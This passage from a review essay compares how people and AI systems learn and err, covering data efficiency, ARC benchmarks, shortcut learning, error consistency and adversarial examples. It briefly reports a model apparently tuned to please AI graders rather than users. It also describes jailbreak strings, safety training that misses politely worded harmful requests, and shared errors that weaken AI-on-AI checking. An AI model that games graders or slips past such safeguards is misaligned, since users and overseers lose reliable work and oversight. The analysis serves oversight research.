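This prior saved both data and computation. But a factor of 1.6 is small compared with a gap of thousands, and the gains on reasoning tests were uneven. With 32 attempts allowed per question, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

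### Whether a better learner would need fewer chips

Byrnes expects someone to find a far larger saving of the same kind. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He points out that the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, that its design has to fit in the genome, and that the same design let people learn farming, science and rocketry, which evolution had not prepared them for. Byrnes guesses that an AI using such an algorithm could train to human level on a single gaming graphics card. After its first impressive results, researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to make it far surpass people at almost everything.

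If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and its abilities would arrive with little warning. He thinks that knowing the location of every large data centre would then help governments only slightly. Safety researchers would have to solve alignment before anyone found the algorithm.

Other AI researchers think most ways of saving data use more computation, so the most data-efficient learners will still need large clusters for training. EfficientZero V2 searches before every move, and BBF trains repeatedly on the same experience. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that Dreamer 4's more powerful world model is slower to run than earlier ones. Even if these researchers are right, a finished model may run on much cheaper hardware than its training required, so controls on training would not stop people from using a stolen copy.

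Lee and colleagues' patterns are not the only exception to this trade-off. On simulated robots, EfficientZero V2 did about as well as another method, TD-MPC2, with the same amount of experience and roughly a thousandth of the computation per decision. But the saving in training was small, since EfficientZero V2 took 2.7 hours to train and TD-MPC2 took 3.3. Current methods can save data and computation together, but not yet on nearly the scale Byrnes expects.

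Byrnes's forecast rests mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* gives a rough figure of 3 × 10²³ operations for a human lifetime, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. A gaming card doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 95 years for that, so Byrnes's guess requires the brain to do much less. But controls on chips could fail well before a gaming card was enough, because many universities and small companies could afford $200,000. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times the estimate for a lifetime.

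Governments might still get a warning. A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argues that someone with a much larger cluster would automate big parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming graphics card could train a superintelligence. Byrnes, who wrote *Foom & Doom 1*, expects language models to be at most a useful tool in finding the new algorithm.

Forethought, by contrast, expects AI systems running in a data centre to design a highly data-efficient algorithm. It argues that an algorithm discovered on virtual tasks would also work on real ones, much as AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if software improvements alone can keep speeding up further improvements, very dangerous abilities could emerge suddenly on existing hardware. Limits on new chips would then come too late, and governments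 would need some control over what companies run on the chips they already have.

Driving could test whether today's methods are missing an algorithm. Byrnes points out that no general learning algorithm can spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Developers could try this with a network as large as the brain and as much computation as they liked. If enlarged versions of today's methods succeeded, there would be less reason to think an algorithm is missing. If they failed, something would be missing, though it might take a lot of computation to run. One researcher who disagrees with Byrnes sees a 60 per cent chance that a vastly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. If that means two years without a break, it is still 250 times as long as a British learner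 practises.

To find out whether learning from less data takes little computation, researchers would need to compare models of increasing size at the same level of skill and report all the computation used, including that spent on imagined moves and generated text. Byrnes's forecast would gain support if the data savings grew with model size while total computation fell. If each further halving of the data took more computation, controls on chips would remain useful for longer. Lee and colleagues' speed-up grew from 1.3 to 1.6 times as their models went from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters, but they have not tested their method with the trillions of tokens that frontier models use.

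## Unfamiliar tasks given to both people and machines

Researchers can also give people and machines the same new task and compare how they learn it, though each learner still brings what it already knows. For years people did much better on such tests, but in 2026 language models overtook them on a set of games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written shortly before the games came out, describes them as easy for humans and hard for AI.

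### New characters and new combinations

In 2015 Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum tested people and programs on handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets. Given one example of a character, they had to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 from that alphabet. People were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time, a convolutional network 13.5 per cent, and a program the researchers had designed for the purpose 3.3 per cent. This last program modelled every character as a set of pen strokes, had learned from 30 other alphabets what strokes are usually like, and searched for the strokes most likely to have produced the image. A machine could therefore learn a character from one example, but only with a prior that people had built for it.

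Another old criticism of neural networks was that they couldn't recombine things they had learned. Anyone who learns a new verb, such as "dax", understands "dax twice" at once. In 2018 Lake and Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks were over 99 per cent accurate on new commands if training had included every word in many combinations. But if they had seen "jump" only by itself in training, they got about 1 per cent of commands such as "jump twice" right.

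Five years later, Lake and Baroni showed that a different kind of training largely fixes this. They made up words for coloured circles and for operations such as "three times". After seeing 14 examples, people interpreted new combinations correctly 81 per cent of the time. A small transformer scored 82 per cent after training on a long series of miniature languages in which the meanings of the words kept changing. Memorising any one meaning didn't help, so the network had to learn to work out meanings from the examples it was given, much like the model in *Learning to Learn a Language*. It still failed on sentence structures it hadn't been trained on.

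### How an ARC puzzle works

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, extends this kind of test to hundreds of different rules. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019 and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

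In one puzzle that LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, analyse, the solver has to pick out the least common object. With the grids reduced to single rows of coloured squares, a puzzle of this kind might look like this:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, red, red, blue | blue |
| Example 2 | green, green, yellow | yellow |
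| Example 3 | red, blue, blue, blue | red |
| Test | green, red, green, green | ? |

The first two examples fit the rule of copying the rightmost square, but in the third the rightmost square is blue and the answer is red. Copying the square with the rarest colour fits all three examples and gives red for the test. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells, so the solver must also work out which cells belong together as objects. LeGris and colleagues found that people and reasoning models both tend to settle for rules that are too simple.

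Machines made slow progress at first. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which briefly trains a network on a puzzle's examples before it answers. Language models did badly regardless of size until OpenAI released o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

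The foundation responded by releasing ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3 per cent. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to an ARC Prize announcement in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In the contest, where entries must run offline on limited hardware, the winning score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

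### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later ones combine several mechanisms.

The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They kept what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can be inside one another, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The games therefore still draw on human priors. They also keep distinct objects, which helped the players in Dubey and colleagues' study more than familiar pictures did.

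The score for a level compares *h*, the number of actions a person needed, with *a*, the number the AI needed:

level score = (h/a)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. An AI that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth would score

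(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 47 per cent

An AI that needs fewer actions than *h* earns a small bonus, which can make up for another level of the game where it took more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the AI can reason for any length of time between them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and *h* is roughly the median for those who completed the level. The foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten finished every level of each game, not that a typical person would score 100. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

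### From half a per cent to 100

The table shows percentage scores on 55 games that the foundation keeps private. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November and December figures come from Faisal.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
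| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2 | – |

Mowshowitz had given a slightly lower figure for Fable 5.2, 79 per cent, in November.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. A language model plays through software called a harness, which shows it each new frame and carries out its moves. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only brief notes, and deleted the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarises a long record instead of cutting it. On the public games, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

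The adapted scores are better for comparing models with people, because the adapted setup gives the model a memory but no hints about the games, and a person who forgot their train of thought after every move would also play badly. The standard scores are more useful for comparing models from different companies, and they also measure how well a model chooses what to write down. Journalists nonetheless treated the difference between the two sets of scores as an embarrassment for OpenAI, as in The Next Web's article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

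Some harnesses contain hints. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another game, because the strategy people had devised fit only the first.

A poor setup can hide much of a model's ability in safety tests. An evaluator who had tested GPT-6 Astra only without its memory would have missed more than a third of what it could do. If governments or companies tie restrictions to test results, they need to test models in the best setup that users could plausibly build.

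### Fewer moves than people

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Eight years earlier, the program in Dubey and colleagues' study had needed over a thousand times as many inputs as people. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. But it found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it uses about as many actions as a person.

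GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its planned moves. For example, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

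However, a count of actions leaves out other resources used in learning. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Much of the model's work happens between moves, when it can try out a plan in its reasoning without lowering its score. Byrnes's objection to leaving imagined games out of the count applies here too.

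People also had little reason to save moves. They earned a $5 bonus for each game they completed, however many actions they took, and pressing a key to see what happens is easier than thinking it through. The models had no information about how they would be scored either, but they reason at length by default. The result shows that a machine can learn a new game in fewer moves than a typical successful human player uses, though people might also manage with fewer if they tried.

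### Practice on similar puzzles

Models may have done well on these tests partly because they had trained on similar ones. The foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while reasoning about a grid of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but its instructions contained no reference to ARC or to colours, so ARC puzzles must have been common in its training data. A developer can also have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The developer can repeat this until a new test puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has trained on.

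Practice probably explains a good part of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on one of the contest's leaderboards. The network is thousands of times smaller than a leading language model, yet it scored about twelve times as high as o3 did in 2025.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for, because only 25 of its 135 games are public and the private ones use mostly different mechanisms. Companies can still build similar games, and they don't publish lists of their training tasks. The contest entries are more open. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard, using an open Chinese model on a single graphics card with no internet connection. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short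 series of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code. Frieder did not train the model's parameters on the test games, so anything the agents learned about a particular game came from their context and files.

Frieder had designed the system for games of this type, though, and one of the submitted versions was trained further on recordings of its own play. The system is like a person who has played many puzzle games and now meets a new one. The practice makes the task less unfamiliar, but the system still has to discover each game's rules. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network is an earlier example on a smaller scale, since it learned how to learn a new language by practising on many others.

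### What the models could see

The scores of under 1 per cent in March may have understated how well the models could reason. A person sees a shape on the grid at a glance, while a language model receives the grid as 4,096 numbers and has to work out which ones form a shape. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on these games.

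The foundation disagrees. It argues that Opus 4.6 must have been able to read the grids of numbers, because its score on one game rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent while it received the same grids. This is convincing for that game, but a hand-made strategy can also tell a model what to look for. Opus 4.6 still scored 0 on the other game, where seeing the objects may have been the difficulty. The low scores at launch were good evidence that models couldn't yet play the games, but they showed little about why the models failed.

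### Choosing experiments

A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to choose actions that will reveal the rules, and scientists face a similar problem when they choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant designed experiments and drew conclusions from them. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill made little difference.

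Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each problem. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, the best models ten months earlier would have been about a quarter as efficient as the best experts.

Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead, but also that Gwern sees serious problems with the benchmark and that some of Astra's score may come from leaked material. The comparison counts the computing power used for experiments but not what the model uses to think. A model has also read far more about AI research than any expert has, so the benchmark tests how well it uses what it knows as much as how well it learns something new.

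Even with these reservations, the result weakens Forethought's argument that AI systems' lower data efficiency would slow AI research. A researcher who learns less from each result can compensate by choosing more informative experiments, and models may already choose them better than people do.

### How a network learns a shortcut

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) explains how shortcuts arise, using the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the training pictures show cows on grass or camels on sand, and a few show the reverse. The trained network classifies every training picture correctly. On new pictures, it labels cows on grass correctly but calls every cow on a beach a camel.

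Suppose the rule "green means cow" is right for 900 of 1,000 training pictures and wrong for the other 100. The network learns this rule easily because the background fills most of each picture. Once it gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on each of the 900 pictures, their losses are about 0.01 each, or 9 in total. If it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01 on each of the 100 exceptions, their losses are about 4.6 each, or 460 in total. Nearly all further changes to the network are therefore driven by the exceptions.

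A network could reduce that loss by learning what a cow looks like or by memorising 100 individual pictures, which a large network has ample capacity to do. Once it has memorised them, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to teach it the animal's shape. Lopez-Paz calls this strategy simplify-and-memorise and offers it as a hypothesis about machine learning in general.

This network would score 90 per cent on a test with the same mixture of pictures, but it would get every cow wrong in a place where all the cows lived on beaches. Arithmetic can produce the same problem. There are only 64 ways to add two binary numbers of up to three digits, so a network can memorise them all, reach zero loss, and then fail on four-digit numbers because it never learned to carry.

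Lopez-Paz's remedy is to look for rules that stay the same when circumstances change. If the pictures come from several farms with different landscapes, the background will predict the animal well on some farms and badly on others, while the animal's shape will predict it everywhere. A training method that favours stable predictors would choose the shape. But this requires someone to notice the landscape, or whatever other circumstance matters, and think of varying it.

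Safety training has the same weakness. If most of the harmful requests in the training examples are crudely worded, a model could learn to refuse crude wording and memorise the polite exceptions. It would do well on a test with the same mixture, but might comply with a new harmful request that is politely worded. Developers can check for this by testing on politely worded harmful requests alone, since good results on the more common crude requests would hide the failures in an overall average.

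### Which older claims survive

Several claims about the limits of neural networks were reasonable when people made them but are now false of the best systems. These systems can recombine familiar parts, infer a new rule from a handful of examples, and master an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people need. Anyone who now says, as Sutskever did in 2025, that models generalise far worse than people must specify what kind of generalisation they mean.

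The claim that people need less experience to acquire a lasting skill still holds, because these models stored what they learned about each game only in their context or files.

People also seem to recover from mistakes in long tasks better than models do. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) compares the length of task that a person or model completes 80 per cent of the time with the length they complete half the time. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute, the first would be 0.32 times the second. A lower ratio means that the risk falls as the work goes on, for example because the person or model notices errors and changes course. The ratio is 0.04 for people. For models, it stayed at about 0.2 from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, even though the length of task they complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours.

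Mineault and colleagues attribute the difference to people's ability to monitor their own thinking, which leaves few traces in the text that models learn from. A mixture of experts and beginners could also explain it, because such a group would produce a low ratio even if no individual ever recovered from a mistake. The beginners would fail early and the experts would carry on.

It is also unclear how far success in the games extends to other tasks. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most real work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) finds the model's symbolic notes impressive, having argued for years that AI needed something like them, but he says the key question is how robust the ability is.

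Early experience with GPT-6.2 Astra is discouraging on this point. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users have complained about the model despite its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. In a game, the next level appears when the player has found the right goal. People seldom give such a clear signal, and a model that has learned to look for one may produce what earns a high grade instead of what the user needs.

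## Comparing mistakes and inner representations

Two learners can get the same score on a test but fail on different questions. A supervisor can guess where an AI system needs checking if it fails where people do, but otherwise its overall score gives little idea of where it will fail. Researchers therefore compare mistakes item by item. Some also compare how people and networks group things internally, since many of the mistakes may begin there.

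### Measuring shared mistakes

Error consistency is how far two learners fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The formula is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two learners agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and a person labels 80 correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 72 pictures (0.9 × 0.8) and both to be wrong on 2 (0.1 × 0.2), so the expected agreement is 74 per cent. If they in fact agree on 80 pictures, then

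k = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23

A k of 0 means the mistakes are unrelated, and a k of 1 means the two fail on exactly the same pictures.

In this example k can't reach 1, because the person makes ten more mistakes than the network. Even if the network failed only on pictures that the person also got wrong, they would agree on 90 pictures and k would be 0.62. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that earlier work often compared learners with very different accuracies, which keeps k low however similar their methods are. When the accuracies are equal, k is the share of answers that one learner would have to copy from the other if it answered independently the rest of the time.

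The measure is also noisy. With 400 pictures, the margin of uncertainty around k spans about 0.2, which is roughly the difference earlier studies found between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 pictures.

### From near zero to partly human

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced this use of k by comparing sixteen convolutional networks with people on odd-looking pictures. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On these, k averaged 0.33 between people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, also scored 0.07 with people but 0.71 with ResNet-50, so its mistakes were much more like the standard network's than like people's.

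A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of distorted pictures (*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, 2021). The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets, although people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The more accurate networks also made more human-like mistakes on five sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other twelve. When Klein and colleagues re-analysed the data, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between networks could have been due to chance.

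Later models have come closer. *LAION-C* (2025) reports k between 0.15 and 0.45 on a newer set of distorted pictures. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared 20 models with people on questions about pictures, and the best model had a k of about 0.4. A person's k with the other participants was 0.51 or 0.63, depending on the test, but slightly below 0.4 when people saw the pictures only briefly.

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) found that 34 of 45 models recognised silhouettes more accurately than people. Four of the 34, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, were also as consistent with people as people are with each other. The rest typically reached 78 per cent of that level. The data don't fully support the paper's title, because the more accurate models' mistakes tended to be slightly more human-like. The test had only 80 pictures, far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend,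 so it can't establish exactly which models belong in the top group.

### Pictures altered to fool a network

The most famous mistakes of neural networks are ones that people almost never make. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. In the best-known example, a year later, Goodfellow and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Pictures altered to cause such mistakes are called adversarial images.

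An attacker can make an adversarial image with backpropagation, the calculation normally used to correct a network's parameters. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and shifts each colour value in the picture slightly in the direction that raises the loss. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If each shift changed the network's score by one unit, random shifts would mostly cancel out and leave a total of around 390, the square root of 150,000. Shifts chosen to push the same way would add up to 150,000, nearly 400 times the effect of random noise that looks just as faint. Real networks don't respond this uniformly, but they are vulnerable because small shifts add up in the same way.

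Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the faint patterns are real clues to what a picture shows. They altered pictures to fool one network, then trained another on the altered pictures with the wrong labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". The second network still classified ordinary pictures far better than chance, so the patterns that made the dog count as a cat must also occur in pictures of real cats. On this view, the network had learned something true about cats that people can't see and an attacker can exploit.

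Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that pictures altered to fool several neural networks also influenced people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. But nobody has found a faint pattern that makes people mistake a panda for a gibbon when they have time to look.

Developers can make networks less vulnerable to altered pictures, a weakness people don't share, by adding such pictures with correct labels to the training data. Geirhos and colleagues tested five networks trained this way in 2021. The training made the networks rely more on shape, as people do, but it also made them worse at handling ordinary distortions. Turning a picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50 per cent.

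Language models have a similar weakness. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found strings of apparent gibberish that made freely available models comply with harmful requests. Some of these strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters the researchers had never seen.

### What the learner saw instead

Error consistency records whether an answer was wrong, but not what the answer was. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) looked at which categories people and networks confuse, and in which direction. They used pictures from 16 categories with 12 kinds of distortion, such as noise, low contrast and rotation.

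Suppose a learner mistakes 6 per cent of bears for dogs but only 2 per cent of dogs for bears, a difference of 4 percentage points. The researchers counted the pairs of categories that had any such difference and calculated its average size across those pairs.

| Learner | Pairs with a difference (%) | Average difference in those pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71 | 4.2 |
| All networks together | 54 | 14.1 |
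| Networks trained on one kind of distortion | 50 | 3.0 |
| Networks trained on several kinds of noise | 58 | 2.5 |

People confused many different pairs of categories, each only rarely. The networks' wrong answers fell mostly into a few categories, and the most common one varied more with the type of distortion than it did for people.

Training on distorted pictures makes a network more robust, but it did not restore the human pattern of confusions. The asymmetries became weaker than in people and still appeared in fewer pairs. These networks scored as human-like on an index of overall asymmetry, because weak asymmetries in few pairs can produce the same total as the human pattern. Fifteen newer networks also had stronger confusions than people, concentrated in fewer pairs. These included several of the networks with the most human-like error consistency scores, so a network can fail on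 the same images as people but give different wrong answers.

The finding about strength is more secure than the one about breadth. A pair counts towards breadth however small its difference, so the number of pairs counted grows as researchers collect more answers. Caglar and colleagues found less breadth in individual people than in the group, and attribute this to the smaller number of trials. But each person's average difference was between 2.4 and 4.3 points, compared with 12 to 15 for standard networks. All the systems were image classifiers, so chatbots that accept pictures may behave differently.

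Mistakes concentrated in one category are easier for a supervisor to notice than the same number spread over every category. If a camera system starts to label a third of its images as birds, a count of its labels will reveal the fault.

### Wrong answers to ARC puzzles

With reasoning models, researchers can ask which wrong rule led to a wrong answer. LeGris and colleagues did this for ARC's coloured-grid puzzles, using answers from over 1,700 people and two freely available reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort.

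The method starts with a short computer program that solves a puzzle correctly. Given a wrong answer, a language model proposes a few changes to the program. Software then runs each altered program and keeps only those that reproduce the wrong answer exactly. In the puzzle about the least common object, for example, replacing a single step may reproduce the answer of someone who picked the rightmost object. The method accounted for about half of people's wrong answers and 51 to 63 per cent of the models'.

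The most common error for both people and models was to do the right sort of thing but base it on the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. This made up 45 per cent of the human errors that the researchers could reconstruct, and 43 to 64 per cent of the models'. People and models also often settled on a rule that fitted only some of the examples. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned for longer, its mistaken rules became less oversimplified, which suggests that some errors come from stopping too early.

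The details differed more. The altered programs had an extra arithmetic step, such as doubling a number or adding one, in about 5 per cent of human errors and 10 to 16 per cent of the models'. People more often left out a single drawing or recolouring step, in about 12 per cent of their errors compared with 2 to 9 per cent of the models'. The extra arithmetic may occur because language models usually receive the grids as digits, whereas people see colours.

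These differences are too small to show whether a person or a model made a particular mistake. LeGris and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors. Given one of each, the classifiers correctly told which was which 65 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the two model settings that were more accurate than people, the classifiers were right at most 63 per cent of the time, which was not reliably above chance.

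The method allows only a few changes to the correct rule, so the comparison covers only errors close to that rule. Stranger errors, where people and models might differ most, are in the half the method couldn't explain. A language model also proposed the changes and sorted the errors into categories, so its biases may have made people and models look more alike.

### Errors that come from predicting text

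Some mistakes that language models make are predictable from their training. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict the next token should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. They tested this with simple ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was improbable.

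Suppose a model is decoding a message that should read "The dog chased the cap". At the last word, its reading of the code might favour "cap" over "cat" by 9 to 1. But in ordinary text, "cat" might be 100 times as likely as "cap" to follow "The dog chased the". If the model multiplies these odds, it will favour "cat" by 100 to 9 and write the wrong word. Combining the odds this way is sensible when text may contain typing errors, but it can cause mistakes when the task is to apply an exact rule.

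If the model read the cipher more reliably, favouring "cap" by 999 to 1, the correct word would be favoured overall by about 10 to 1. Better reasoning should therefore shrink the effect without quite removing it, and later results fit this. When McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it did far better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also used more reasoning on the improbable ones. A current model that can run code avoids the problem by writing a short decoding program, whose output doesn't depend on how likely the sentence is.

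Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI made a related argument in 2025 about invented facts. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. They showed that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests give no marks for "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

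These accounts help people who test AI systems decide where to look for mistakes. A model that handles common requests well may fail on a rare variant, or replace an unusual instruction with the usual one. Testers can write cases in which the correct continuation is improbable, such as a medicine label with an uncommon dose. People also read what they expect to see, for example when proofreading their own writing, but the size of the effect in GPT-4 would surprise someone who had seen it decode an ordinary sentence perfectly.

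### When AI models fail together

Similar training may lead two models to make the same mistake. This weakens the common safety measure of using one AI system to check another.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A checker answers the same questions, and a supervisor looks into every disagreement. Mistakes that both make go unnoticed. Their number follows from the two accuracies and k:

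| Checker | Checker's accuracy | k with the first model | Mistakes that go unnoticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with unrelated errors | 90% | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| AI with related errors | 90% | 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| Person | 80% | 0.1 | 33 | 167 |

The values of k are invented, but they show how much shared errors matter. The two AIs are equally accurate, but the second lets through more than five times as many mistakes as the first. A less accurate person catches more of the model's mistakes than the second AI does, but also raises many more false alarms.

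There is good evidence that language models share errors. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more closely related errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Models used as judges tended to favour answers from models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for how good those models were.

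LeGris and colleagues found something similar on puzzles. Puzzle difficulty for people and for models correlated at 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. Three of the four settings were the same model at different levels of effort, so the difference is weaker evidence than it looks.

Shared training data is a likely reason that models make the same mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2021 that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts. Consistent with this, the errors of two networks with the same design but very different training pictures matched less closely than those of two networks with different designs but the same training pictures. The early results on vision call for caution, though. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that k between networks averaged 0.23,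 about the same as between monkeys, and suggests that biases in the final step from internal activity to a label had inflated the earlier, higher figures. This objection doesn't apply to the language-model studies, which compared the answers the models gave to users.

Using checkers from several companies therefore helps less than one might expect. Developers can get more from checks that work differently, such as running a program's tests or having software verify a proof line by line. They can also have people examine a random sample of the answers on which all the models agree, because comparing the models' answers won't reveal mistakes they share.

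### Training vision models on human comparisons

Another way to deal with inhuman mistakes is to change the internal representations behind them. A vision network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, its representation of the picture, and treats two pictures as similar if their lists are similar. Psychologists study what people treat as similar by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, report that most vision models choose the cat, because they respond more to background colour and texture.

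Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, argue that networks capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones, such as whether something is an animal, a category that includes both dogs and fish although they look nothing alike. One network represented lizards as close to plants and fruit with similar colours and textures. The team developed a method called AligNet to correct this and published it in *Nature* in November 2025.

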